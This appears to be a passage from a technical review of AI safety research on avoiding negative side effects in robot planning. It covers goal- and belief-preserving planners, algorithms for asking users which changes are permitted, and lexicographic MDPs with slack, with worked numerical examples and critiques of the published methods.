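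Those two problems show why the number of changed fluents is a poor measure of harm. In wildlife, the fluent-preserving plan changed 13 fluents instead of 17 but still blocked all three animal goals. In floortile-a, it changed 2 fluents instead of 6 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. This is probably because a single fluent, such as where a robot stops or which tile is painted, can determine whether another robot has a way through. Klassen and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about plan quality, because so much depends on the details of each domain.

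Avoiding side effects made planning much slower. Finding an ordinary plan took about half a second in every problem. For the problems in the table, the search took 6 to 20 seconds for a fluent-preserving plan, 5 to 10 for a policy-preserving plan and 14 to 97 for a goal-preserving plan. The rewriting took up to 18 seconds more. These times are not strictly comparable, because the goal-preserving version uses conditional effects. The first planner, LM-Cut, could not handle them, so Klassen and colleagues used LAMA instead.

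They also added irrelevant objects to storage-c. The side effects stayed the same, but tripling the number of objects raised the rewriting time from about 1 second to 50 and the search time for a fluent-preserving plan from 7 seconds to 164. Their program writes out every action for every combination of objects before it rewrites the problem, a step they expect a better implementation could avoid. So far, the method is a proof of concept on small problems.

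### What the goal and policy counts leave out

The planner protects only the goals in the set H, and Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might disturb the environment even more to preserve them, and so block goals that nobody listed. For example, a truck might make a long detour to spare the beaver and spill oil across the path of a fox. In principle H could contain every possible goal, but even 20 fluents give more than a million possible states that someone might want to reach. The preliminary report suggests learning from experience which goals are common, such as borrowing a book in a library. That would help much less with rare goals, such as reaching a fire exit, than with routine ones.

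The counts also cover only the next goal that somebody attempts. If two roommates each want an egg for dinner and the robot leaves only one in the fridge, the planner tests each roommate's goal separately from the same saved state. It finds that each can have an egg and counts no goal side effect, even though only one of them can eat it. The method doesn't consider later goals in a sequence or how the other agents affect one another, and it cannot handle agents that act at the same time as the robot.

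The score also does not distinguish between a goal that is still easy to reach and one that has become very hard. If the robot leaves the last egg at the bottom of a locked freezer and the roommate has the key, the goal still counts as reachable. Klassen and colleagues mention that one could count the extra effort other agents need as a side effect, but they did not implement this.

As with explicit prohibitions, the planner misses any harm that its model cannot represent. A planner that computes how to preserve other agents' goals can also compute how to block them. The paper points to Stackelberg planning, an existing field in which one player looks for low-effort actions that make the other player's plan take as much effort as possible.

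### Side effects on what people know and believe

A robot can also cause trouble by changing what people know. If it moves the plates to another cupboard while tidying the kitchen, it damages nothing, but the next cook will look in the wrong place. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, define an epistemic side effect as a change in agents' knowledge or beliefs that an agent's actions cause but its objective does not explicitly specify. They count a belief as knowledge only if it is true, so a person can lose knowledge without changing their mind. If someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, the owner still believes it is there, but that belief is now false.

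Some epistemic side effects create false beliefs, and others create ignorance, as when a robot clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder and no longer knows exactly where they are. A true belief can also do harm. In one example, Bob stays at home during a pandemic because he wrongly believes the mall is closed. His virtual assistant tells him it is open, so he goes there and gets infected. Revealing a surprise party is a milder case.

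To avoid some of these effects, Klassen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error, instead of a symbolic planner. They extended a method that Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) had introduced in *Be Considerate* for settings where everyone can see everything. A robot acts first and a human acts afterwards. When the robot's last action takes it from state s to the final state s′, it receives

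α₁ · r(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s′)]

Here r is the robot's own reward and γ is the discount factor. V(h, s′) is the total reward the human can expect from state s′ onward, given the history h of what the human has observed. E is the average over the tasks and habits the robot thinks the human may have. The weights α₁ and α₂ were 1 and 4.01 in the experiments, so the robot gave the human's expected reward about four times as much weight as its own reward.

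The history h is the important addition, because two people in the same kitchen will act differently if only one of them saw where the robot put the plates.

Klassen and colleagues compared three robots in experiments where the robot cooked a meal and then a human used the kitchen. The human could not see what the robot did or what was inside closed cupboards. Each action lost one point, and the table shows how many extra points the human lost with each robot.

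| Situation | Robot ignores the human | Robot assumes the human sees everything | Robot considers what the human has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: human wants the dishes and checks both cupboards if necessary | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: human wants the utensils and checks both cupboards if necessary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: human wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | Human never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| D: the floor is wet, and the robot can knock over the warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
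| E: an open cupboard would reveal food that has expired | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In A, B and C, the robot did not know whether the human wanted dishes or utensils. The robot that ignored the human put everything in the corner cupboard because that was fastest. The one that assumed full visibility put everything in the right-hand cupboard, which would save steps for a human who knew where to look. Only the third robot put each item back where the human expected it, and it lost four points by doing so. In D it walked around the sign, and in E it closed the cupboard door so that the human would not find and eat the spoiled food.

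Situations D and E are more informative because a robot designed to help but that assumed full visibility did no better there than one that ignored the human. However, the researchers wrote the human's possible policies by hand and gave the robot a full view of the kitchen. They suggest that a robot could learn people's aims by watching them, but they did not test this.

The formula can also reward the robot for making the human's life easier than it was at the start, which goes beyond avoiding harm. Klassen and colleagues propose preventing this by capping the human's term at its value in the initial state. The formula also penalizes the robot for causing a false belief only if the belief lowers the human's expected reward. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be misled would want a separate penalty, but it is hard to say when it should apply, because people usually find some false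 beliefs acceptable. Klassen and colleagues give the example of belief in the tooth fairy.

### Planning with preferences about beliefs

*Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, 2023) brought beliefs back into symbolic planning. Its planner has a fluent for each relevant belief, such as "Alice believes that the key is in the drawer", and its actions can change beliefs as well as physical facts. Given a goal and weighted preferences, it looks for a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies preferences with the highest total weight. It turns unsatisfied preferences into penalties with the same technique as the 2022 planner. One can describe that earlier planner as having a preference against each possible side effect.

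The planner can automatically generate four kinds of preference for every agent and every literal: that the agent should correctly believe the literal, wrongly believe it, believe it whether or not it is true, or at least consider it possible.

The tests used two domains in which agents walk around and make announcements that may be false. In the largest problem, with eight agents besides the planning agent, the shortest listed plan for the goal alone had 7 actions. With preferences for correct beliefs added, the planner found a 32-action plan that satisfied 60 of 128 preferences. The maximum possible was 64, because no agent can believe both a statement and its negation. The search was limited to 30 seconds, and some of the other plans were known not to be the best possible. For example, in a problem with the same number of agents and a smaller goal, the planner satisfied only 37 of 128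 preferences.

A preference for correct beliefs can lead a planner to do more than avoid side effects. If people were ignorant to begin with, leaving their beliefs unchanged doesn't satisfy the preference, but informing them does. This may be welcome after a robot has moved the plates, but less so in the surprise party example. With preferences for wrong beliefs, the same planner found a 27-action plan for the largest problem that left agents with 52 misconceptions.

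The planner also compares everyone's beliefs with its own to decide whether they are mistaken. If it wrongly believes that the plates are in the left cupboard, it counts a person who knows where they are as mistaken, and may add an announcement to its plan to correct that person.

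## Asking the user which side effects are allowed

A planner that only counts side effects may take a long detour around a carpet that its owner was about to throw away. The robot could ask the user which side effects are allowed, but few users would put up with a question about every object in the house. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for the few questions whose answers could change the plan. Their 2018 algorithm is for a robot that already has a safe plan and may ask one question to find a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with a robot that does not yet have a safe plan and must keep asking until it finds one or can prove that none exists.

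### Planning with every unknown feature locked

As before, the robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the user permits changing it. Both algorithms assume that the robot's lists of free and locked features may be incomplete but are never wrong. The robot looks for the safely-optimal policy, which is the best policy among those that change only features known to be free.

It finds this policy with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of variables under constraints that are also weighted sums. The variables are occupancy measures. For each state s and action a, x(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the robot walks along a corridor without turning back, the first cell counts 1, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81. The program is

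maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to two constraints. For every state s′,

Σ x(s′, a′) = γ · Σ x(s, a) · T(s′ | s, a) + (1 if s′ is the initial state, otherwise 0)

and for every state s in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value, and every action a,

x(s, a) = 0

The sum being maximised is the policy's value. The first constraint ensures that x describes a possible journey, because the robot can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from another state. The second constraint keeps the robot out of every state with a forbidden change. Once a solver has found the best x, the robot takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of the x values for all actions in s.

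The 2020 version adds a constraint that the policy spend at least an amount of time δ_G in goal states. Without this constraint, a robot that stood still forever would count as safe.

The ban on forbidden states is absolute, so a policy that might take an action with even a one-in-a-million chance of dirtying a locked carpet does not satisfy the program. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting an upper limit on the time spent in unsafe states instead when outcomes are uncertain, but this would no longer guarantee that the robot leaves the carpet clean.

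The program also grows quickly with the number of features, because each state is a combination of all their values. A 6×6 grid with ten carpets has 36 × 2¹⁰ = 36,864 combinations of robot position and carpet condition, and each further carpet doubles the number. According to the 2018 paper, the program can be intractable for large problems, and faster approximate methods may lose the guarantee of safety, the guarantee of the best policy, or both.

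### Finding the features that matter

In the room with the switch, the robot starts with seven unknown features: the carpet, three boxes and three doors. Asking about a feature is useful only if the robot's best policy would change that feature under some set of answers. A policy that is best under some set of answers is called a dominating policy, and the unknown features that dominating policies change are called relevant features. The obvious way to find both is to plan once for every possible set of locked features, which means planning 2⁷ = 128 times in this room.

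An algorithm called DomPolicies gets the same result with far less planning. It starts with nothing locked and notes what the best policy changes. It then locks those features in various combinations, replans, and adds any newly changed features to its list. It works from small combinations to large ones and stops when it has dealt with every combination of the features on the list. In the switch room it has to solve the linear program only five times:

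| Features locked | Best route | What the route changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | π1, across the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | π2, moving b1 | b1, d2 |
| Carpet, b1 | π3, moving b2 | b2, d2 |
| Carpet, d2 | None exists | |
| Carpet, b1, b2 | π4, around the boxes | d2 |

The list of relevant features ends up containing four: the carpet, b1, b2 and d2. Four features have 16 subsets, and the algorithm has skipped 11 of them. It skips a set when an earlier result already gives the answer. Suppose the robot has planned with the features L locked, and the best policy changes the features R. If a larger set includes L but nothing from R, the same policy is still allowed and still the best, so the robot doesn't need to plan again.

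The first row of the table therefore settles the seven other subsets that leave out the carpet, since the robot will cross the carpet whether or not the boxes and d2 are locked. The second row settles "carpet and b2", because π2 doesn't move b2. Because locking more features cannot open a closed route, the fourth row settles the three larger sets that contain both the carpet and d2, bringing the total to 11.

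Box b3 and door d3 never enter the list, because none of the routes changes them. Door d1 is left out too, because it is already open and no best route closes it. The robot never planned with b3 locked, but doing so could not produce a new route. If the best policy under some set of answers leaves b3 alone, that policy is still available when b3 is locked, and the extra restriction cannot make any other policy better. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of this argument, so DomPolicies always finds every dominating policy.

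How much planning the algorithm avoids depends on the layout. If there are n carpets and each is the next-best alternative to the one before, the algorithm plans n + 1 times. In a less favorable example from the paper, it plans for half of all subsets, and in the worst case it plans for every subset of the relevant features.

### One question to improve a safe plan

Suppose the user has said that the robot may open d2 but must keep the carpet clean. Route π4 is now safe, so the robot could stop asking, but π4 is the slowest of the four routes, and permission to move a box would shorten the trip. The 2018 algorithm is designed for this situation and lets the robot interrupt the user once to ask about k features. The user answers separately for each feature. With k = 2, the robot could ask whether it may move box 1 or box 2, and learn that it may move only box 1.

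The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues describes the 2018 agent as asking only when it has no safe policy. But in the 2018 paper, the algorithm for choosing the question starts from a safe policy and tries to improve on it.

The best question depends on answers the robot has not yet heard. If it knew how likely each answer was, it could choose the question with the best average result. Without such probabilities, it can choose the question that it would regret least in the worst case. Let u(q, C) be the value of the best safe policy after the robot has asked question q, when C is the set of features that the user really allows it to change. The robot may then change the features it already knew were free, plus those that are in both q and C. The maximum regret of q is

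MR(q) = max [u(q′, C) − u(q, C)]

where the maximum is over all rival questions q′ about k features and all possible sets C. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is why the method is called minimax regret.

One can picture an adversary who hears the robot's question and then picks the rival question and the user's real permissions that make the robot's choice look as bad as possible.

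The slides for Zhang and colleagues' conference talk give an example with three carpets and k = 2, in which one question has a maximum regret of 10 and another a maximum regret of 1. One layout that gives these numbers has three routes to the switch. The first touches no carpet and has a cost of 20. The second has a cost of 10 but requires permission to cross carpet c3. The third requires permission to cross c1, and its cost is 0 if the robot may also cross c2 and 1 if it has to walk around c2.

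| Question | What the adversary lets the user allow | Best rival's result | This question's result | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 and c2 | Only c3 | −10 | −20 | 10 |
| c1 and c3 | c1 and c2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| c2 and c3 | c1 and c2 | 0 | −20 | 20 |

The robot should ask about c1 and c3 rather than c1 and c2. Knowing about c2 saves only 1, even though the optimal route crosses both c1 and c2.

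The adversary gains nothing by making features free that the rival question doesn't mention, since the robot couldn't use them after asking either question. The adversary therefore only needs to choose one dominating policy that changes at most k unknown features, and make exactly those features free. DomPolicies has already found these policies, so the robot can check them instead of every combination of rival question and permissions.

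The robot could now calculate the maximum regret of every possible question, but ten relevant features already allow 210 questions about four of them. The algorithm MMRQ-k (minimax-regret querying with k features) uses two shortcuts, and Zhang and colleagues prove that neither can make it miss the best question:

- It starts with a small pool of features and considers only questions about those. After evaluating a question, it adds the features that the adversary's policy changes. When no adversary brings in anything new, the pool is large enough. With n carpets that are each the next-best alternative to the one before, and k = 2, the pool stops growing at three carpets and the algorithm ignores the rest.
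- It skips a question if an adversary it has already met would do at least as much damage to it as to an earlier question. This happens when, among the features that the adversary's policy changes, the new question covers only features that the earlier question also covered.

An earlier paper, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012), used minimax regret to choose questions about the reward function itself, in problems with 1000 state-action pairs. The robot found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average. It asked no questions about most pairs and up to eight about some of the others. By contrast, a single question settles whether a change is permitted, but the robot doesn't learn from the answer how much the user minds the change.

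### How the single question performed

Zhang and colleagues tested MMRQ-k on a 6×6 grid where the robot starts in the bottom left corner and has to turn off a switch in the top right. It can move up, right, or diagonally up and right. Ten carpets lie in random places, and the robot does not know which of them it may dirty. Each step onto bare floor carries a random penalty between 0 and 1, and steps onto carpets carry none, so the robot generally prefers to walk on carpets. The left column and the top row never have carpets, so there is always a safe route. The robot asks one question about k carpets before it moves. The results cover 1500 trials with different carpet positions.

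The comparison included five other ways to choose a question:

- evaluate every possible question about k relevant features (brute force);
- build the question greedily, by repeatedly adding the features that an adversary would exploit (a method called Chain of Adversaries, adapted from earlier work on recommender systems);
- choose relevant features at random;
- choose unknown features at random;
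- ask nothing.

The score was each question's maximum regret, rescaled so that the best possible question gets 0 and a useless one gets 1. MMRQ-k always matched brute force, as the proof guarantees, and needed less computing time. Brute force became so slow that the paper shows its times only for k up to 3. *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a short version of the same work, adds that Chain of Adversaries was faster than MMRQ-k but did not always find the best question. It also reports that asking at random or not at all did considerably worse than either method.

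MMRQ-k had the largest advantage with ten relevant features and k = 4. When the robot could ask about only one or two carpets, the greedy method often found the right ones, and when it could ask about nearly all of them, any choice worked. So greedy questions are probably good enough for many purposes, unless there are many relevant features and the robot can ask about a moderate number of them.

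This score favours MMRQ-k because it measures exactly what MMRQ-k minimises. A fairer test is the average regret when the user allows each change with some probability p. Zhang and colleagues report that MMRQ-k beat Chain of Adversaries on this measure too, except at extreme values of p. When p is very low, the choice of question hardly matters because the user refuses nearly everything. Chain of Adversaries, the greedy method, does about as well as MMRQ-k when p is close to 1, because its optimism is then usually justified.

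Another test included doors that the robot may open as long as it closes them before the end. Using Chain of Adversaries, the robot asked whether door d2 was forbidden and whether it would have to close d2 afterwards. Using MMRQ-k, it asked whether d2 was forbidden and whether the carpet was. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so knowing about the carpet is more useful.

### When the robot has no safe plan

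The robot in the switch room starts with no safe route, and MMRQ-k needs one to improve on. The 2020 algorithm asks about one feature at a time and stops as soon as it knows either that some policy is safe or that none can be. If some policy is safe, the robot follows the best one it knows. Otherwise, it tells the user that it cannot do the task safely. The algorithm uses an estimate of how likely the user is to allow each change, and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average. If the user is willing to answer more questions after the robot has found a safe policy, the robot can switch to the 2018 method.

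Reaching each conclusion is a form of the set-cover problem, a standard problem in computer science. In this form, one is given a collection of sets and must choose a group of items that includes at least one from every set.

To prove that no safe policy exists, the robot takes the set of unknown features that each dominating policy changes. The proof is complete when every set contains a feature that the user has locked. In the switch room, the sets are {carpet}, {b1, d2}, {b2, d2} and {d2}, so no safe policy exists if the user locks the carpet and d2.

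The robot can prove that a safe policy exists once every feature of one route is free, but this condition doesn't show which question would be most useful when several routes are still possible. Zhang and colleagues therefore use blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of features that closes every route if all of them are locked, but leaves a route open if any one of them is free. They call it an irreducible infeasible set, a term from linear programming. A safe policy exists when every blocking set contains a feature that the user has declared free. The switch room has only one blocking set, {carpet, d2}, so the robot can find out whether a safe route exists by asking at most two questions, neither of them about a box.

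The paper also gives a shortcut for computing the blocking sets. It takes every set of relevant features that shares exactly one feature with each route. This works in the paper's examples but not always. Suppose one route changes features a and b, another changes b and c, and a third changes a and c. Locking a and b closes all three routes, but the shortcut omits this set because it shares two features with the first route. The shortcut finds no blocking sets here, so a program that relied on it would conclude, without asking the user anything, that a safe policy exists. The linear program would then fail to produce one. The robot would do no damage, but it would have stopped asking too soon. Computing the blocking sets from their definition gives the right answer.

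### Which feature to ask about first

A small example from the 2020 paper shows how much the order of questions matters. Two routes lead to a switch. The upper one changes features φ1 and φ2, and the lower one changes φ1 and φ3. The user allows a change to φ1 with probability 0.5, and changes to φ2 and φ3 with probability 0.6 each.

One natural strategy is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask about the feature on it that the user is most likely to allow. The paper calls this the most-likely-policy heuristic. Here both routes have the same chance of being safe, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the robot can pick either. If it picks the upper one, it asks about φ2.

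If φ2 is free (probability 0.6), the robot asks about φ1, and the answer settles the matter either way. If φ2 is locked (0.4), only the lower route is left, and the robot asks about φ3. If φ3 is locked as well, no safe route exists and it stops. If φ3 is free (0.6), it still has to ask about φ1. The average number of questions is

1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.6 × 1) = 2.24

The better strategy begins with φ1, which both routes need. If φ1 is locked (0.5), no safe route exists and the robot stops after one question. If it is free (0.5), the robot asks about φ2, and only if φ2 is locked (0.4) does it also ask about φ3. The average is now

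1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.7

The robot saves about half a question on average by asking first about the feature that could rule out everything at once, although the user is less likely to allow it.

Finding the best order by comparing all possible orders soon becomes impractical, so Zhang and colleagues choose one question at a time with a score. Their set-cover heuristic rates a feature by the progress it would make towards both conclusions:

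(probability of free) × (share of blocking sets that contain the feature) + (probability of locked) × (share of routes that contain it)

In the example, the blocking sets are {φ1} and {φ2, φ3}. Feature φ1 is in one of the two blocking sets and in both routes, so its score is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Features φ2 and φ3 each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The robot correctly asks about φ1.

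If the robot knew in advance which of the two conclusions was true, such step-by-step choices would be guaranteed to come close to the best possible order, because a question's expected progress can only shrink as other answers come in (a property called adaptive submodularity). The robot does not know which is true, so the guarantee does not extend to the combined score, and the paper leaves a performance bound to future work.

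The set-cover heuristic can pick a poor question when one conclusion is much more likely than the other. Suppose the user allows a change to φ1 with probability 0.9, and to φ2 and φ3 with probability 0.1 each. The heuristic picks φ1, by a score of 0.55 to 0.5. But the probability that a safe route exists is only 0.9 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.171, so the robot should try to prove that there is none, and the quickest way is to ask about φ2 and then φ3. Starting with φ1 takes 2.71 questions on average, while starting with φ2 takes 2.09.

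A second heuristic, based on what the paper calls the inverse coverage ratio, handles this case. For each of the two conclusions, it multiplies the probability that the conclusion is true by the number of sets still to cover, then divides by the number of sets that the best next question would cover on average. Adding the two results gives a rough estimate of how many questions remain. The robot asks the question that will leave the lowest estimate. In the example, the estimate is about 3.3 after a question about φ1 and 1.2 after one about φ2. The true averages are 1.71 and 1.09, so the estimate is too high for φ1 but ranks the two questions correctly.

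### How the sequence of questions performed

The 2020 experiments again use a 6×6 grid with random carpets, but with five random walls and no guaranteed safe route. The robot moves up, down, left and right. In one experiment there were 10 to 14 carpets, and each had a random probability between 0 and 1 that the user would allow the robot to dirty it. Each result is an average over 200 layouts.

The set-cover and inverse-coverage heuristics both asked nearly as few questions as the best possible order, and fewer than the most-likely-policy heuristic and three others that try to raise or lower the probability that a safe policy exists. Calculating the best order took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than either heuristic. The inverse-coverage heuristic came slightly closer to the best order than the set-cover heuristic but took slightly longer. The absolute differences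 in the number of questions were modest, since every method averaged roughly 1.5 to 3.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of carpets at 14 and varied how permissive the user was. For example, they drew all the probabilities from between 0 and 0.5, or from between 0.1 and 0.6. The two heuristics stayed closest to the best order in every range, while simpler methods did well only in some. A method aimed only at finding a safe policy did well with permissive users, and one aimed only at ruling out a safe policy did well with strict users. A method that had almost matched the set-cover heuristic in the first experiment did much worse for some kinds of user.

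The largest test had a 10×10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls, where finding every route and every blocking set would have taken too long. The robot searched for them for five seconds, used what it had found to choose a question, and used the linear program to check whether it was finished. The best order of questions could not be calculated, so the heuristics were compared with an oracle that knew all the user's answers in advance and asked only the questions needed to show whether a safe route existed. The inverse-coverage heuristic again came closest to the oracle. In both papers a program supplied the user's answers, so the experiments measure how many questions the robot asks and how long it computes, but not whether people can answer the questions.

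### Mistaken, uncertain and connected answers

Both methods treat the user's first answer about a feature as final, so they depend on the user being right. If the user wrongly refuses permission, the robot takes a slower route or gives up, but if the user wrongly grants it, the robot does damage and has no reason to check again. This second risk grows with the number of permissions a route needs. If one permission in twenty is a mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a route that needs three permissions has about a 14% chance of relying on at least one mistake. Saisubramanian and colleagues list biased and delayed feedback among the main obstacles to learning about side effects from people.

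Users may also not know the answer. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) addresses this in a related setting, where a robot learns what a user values from comparisons between behaviours and from questions about features. The simulated users gave noisy answers and could skip a feature question when they were unsure. In one example, allowing skips raised the probability that the robot assigned to the user's true preferences after 40 rounds from 0.012 to 0.016. The gain is small, but it suggests that a forced answer can be worse than none. The methods of Zhang and colleagues could handle "I don't know" safely by leaving the feature unknown, and so locked, though the robot might then never reach either of its conclusions. A user who finds features hard to judge could instead comment on single actions or approve a whole plan. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*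 (2024), the robot chooses the most informative type of feedback at each stage.

Both papers also assume that answers are independent, so the robot learns nothing about the other boxes when the user refuses to let it move one, though a person would expect the boxes to be alike. The 2018 paper suggests that when all boxes are known to have the same status, the robot should ask about only one. Some permissions also depend on circumstances. For example, the user may not mind open inside doors as long as the front door is shut. To represent this exactly, DomPolicies would have to consider combinations of feature values instead of single features, and in the worst case there are as many combinations as states. A cruder but safe alternative is to assume the stricter rule everywhere, for example by closing every door again even where the user wouldn't mind it being open.

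The 2020 method assumes the robot knows the probability that the user will allow each change. A bad estimate makes the robot ask unnecessary questions but does not make it less safe, because it still changes only what the user has explicitly allowed.

### Users who picture the world differently

A question about box b1 is useful only if the user knows which box that is and what moving it involves. The 2020 paper assumes that the user understands the robot's features. That is reasonable for carpets and doors, but many systems describe the world in terms their users don't understand. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) asks users how important features are to infer a reward function. It found these questions particularly useful when the features are interpretable, but it also aimed to learn about low-level features that are not. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that how to choose representations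 people can understand is largely an open problem.

Even with shared features, the user may be wrong about what the robot can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give the example of a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state and avoid an unsafe one by pressing one of two switches. If the supervisor mixes up the switches, any reward function that looks right to them will send the robot to the unsafe state. Asking them for a better reward function would not help, because their expectations are sound and they are wrong only about the switches.

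Their method therefore infers the expectations behind the reward function. It uses two models, one of the world as the user imagines it and one of the world as the robot knows it. In the user's model, it finds the states that no optimal policy visits, which the user might want the robot to avoid, and the states that every optimal policy visits, which might be part of the goal. It then looks for a policy in the robot's model that avoids every state in the first set and visits every state in the second. If there is one, the robot doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise, a linear program identifies the states that prevent such a policy, and the robot asks the user whether it has to avoid or visit them. It removes or confirms those states based on the answers and searches again.

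Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this in five kinds of grid world, from 3×3 to 12×12 cells, with small errors in the user's model. In one, for example, the robot can use a moving walkway that the user doesn't know about. The average number of questions was between 1.4 and about 14, and the slowest group of problems took just under four minutes on average. The method guarantees that the robot will not violate the user's expectations, but only if the robot has a correct copy of the user's model and the user's answers are correct. The experiments gave the robot a correct copy.

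### Too many possible policies

The same experiments tested MMRQ-k with k = 2 and every feature unknown. It solved no problems within the 30-minute limit because it spent the time computing dominating policies, whose number can grow exponentially. This is the clearest evidence against the approach, though the comparison is not quite fair. Zhang and colleagues had run MMRQ-k 1500 times on 6×6 grids with ten unknown carpets, so its failure even on 3×3 mazes probably has to do with how the problems were translated into features. Mechergui and Sreedharan also did not test the 2020 algorithm, which is closer to their problem and can work with an incomplete list of policies.

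The robot can shorten the list in several ways. If it may ask about only two features, it can ignore every policy that would need permission for three. It can also stop searching after a few seconds, as in the test with 40 carpets, or group similar features together. These shortcuts don't endanger the user's belongings, because the robot uses the list only to choose questions. The linear program produces the policy that the robot finally follows, and it still treats every feature without permission as locked. A poor list leads to less useful questions, and in the worst case the robot has to ask about every unknown feature before it finds a safe policy.

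## Learning penalties from human feedback and replanning

The questions in the previous section were all about changes the robot could already predict. A robot whose model doesn't include dirt can't predict that it will dirty a rug, so it can't ask about it. Saisubramanian and colleagues designed the method in their 2022 paper for this kind of robot.

### From feedback to a new plan

The method has three steps:

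1. The robot collects data on the penalty R_N(s, a) for taking action a in state s, either from a person or by exploring.
2. It fits a model to the data, which predicts the penalty for actions and states it has no feedback on.
3. It replans, using the predicted penalty as a second reward function.

For the second step, the robot uses random forest regression, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In the box-pushing experiments, the trees' only inputs are whether the robot is pushing the box and what type of surface it is on. Feedback about one patch of rug therefore applies to every patch of the same type.

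The robot's original model of its task does not change. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, a short first version of the work, point out that if the designers rebuilt the whole model after each new side effect they discovered, they would have to test it exhaustively before using the robot again.

### Ranking the task above the side effects

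The robot replans with a lexicographic MDP, which has several reward functions in a fixed order of importance. Under a strict ranking, a lower-ranked reward matters only when plans tie on all the higher-ranked ones, which is often too rigid. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) gives the example of a partly self-driving car whose driver wants a short trip but also wants to do little of the driving. If travel time always came first, the car would not take a route that was one second longer, even if it saved the driver an hour at the wheel.

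They therefore added slack, written δ, which is the loss the user accepts in the more important objective to improve the less important one. Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first and side effects second. The robot should find the policy π with the lowest expected penalty, provided that

V₁*(s₀) − V₁^π(s₀) ≤ δ

Here V₁* is the highest task value any policy can achieve from the initial state s₀, and V₁^π is the task value of π. With δ = 0, the robot avoids a side effect only if it can do so without reducing the task value below V₁*.

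The robot could instead optimize a weighted sum of the task reward and the penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues decided against this because the two may have different units, such as minutes of travel and the cost of cleaning a rug. The weights would need careful tuning and might not guarantee any level of task performance. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which a two-part reward is necessary because no single reward function can represent someone's preferences in an MDP.

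The user can choose the slack, or the robot can calculate how much it needs to avoid side effects altogether:

1. It finds the best policy for the task, ignoring side effects, and notes its value.
2. It removes every action that causes a side effect and finds the best remaining policy.
3. The slack is the difference between the two values. If no remaining policy completes the task, the slack is infinite, which means that some side effect is unavoidable.

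The robot can do this only after it has learned which actions cause side effects. The calculation also doesn't compare the last reduction in side effects with the task value lost to achieve it. In an example from the paper, a robot that may lose half of its task value avoids all side effects, while one that may lose a quarter still has an expected penalty of three. With the larger slack, the robot will use all of it to avoid that penalty. A user who finds this excessive has to set a lower slack.

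### The detour around the rug

Suppose the robot needs 10 steps to push the box across the rug and 14 to go around it. Each step costs 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. A route of n steps then costs

1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.95ⁿ) / 0.05

This gives 8.03 for the route across the rug and 10.25 for the detour, so the calculated slack is 2.22. With this slack, the robot should go around the rug.

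However, the published planning method doesn't compare whole routes. It works out Q₁(s, a), the task value of taking action a in state s and then following the best policy for the task. In each state, the robot may take only the actions for which

max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η, where η = (1 − γ)δ

and the maximum is over all actions a′. The robot then looks for the policy with the lowest penalty among those that use only permitted actions.

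In the example, η is 0.05 × 2.22, or about 0.11. If the robot makes one unnecessary move and then takes the fastest way to the goal, the trip takes at least 11 steps instead of 10. The eleventh step lowers the return by 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which is more than five times η. This rules out the first step of the detour, so the robot pushes the box across the rug even though its slack is exactly enough for the detour.

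The factor (1 − γ) covers the worst case, in which the robot loses η at every step forever. Its total loss would then be η + γη + γ²η + …, which equals η / (1 − γ), or δ. A robot that makes one short detour loses far less than δ. Wray and colleagues say that one can relax the bound in practice, but this weakens the guarantee. If the robot were allowed to lose the full 2.22 in every state, it could take the detour, but the limit on its total loss would rise to 2.22 / 0.05, or about 44. That limit would guarantee nothing, because even a robot that walked forever without arriving would have a total cost of only 20.

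The rule excludes every such detour, whatever its length or the discount factor, as long as all steps cost the same and moves always succeed. If the fastest route has n steps and the clean one has n + m, the allowance is γⁿ − γⁿ⁺ᵐ, which is always less than γⁿ, the least that an unnecessary step can cost. A similar problem arises with a car that can avoid splashing by slowing down, if driving slowly costs one extra point per move. The slack cannot exceed 1 / (1 − γ), the extra cost of driving slowly forever, so the allowance for a single move is always below one point.

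Saisubramanian and colleagues do not discuss this problem. They report that robots using the calculated slack caused far fewer side effects. That result is hard to explain under the published rule unless the test grids had clean routes that were just as fast. The penalties in their results tended to fall as the slack grew, so it is more likely that their program applied the slack more loosely than the published rule does.

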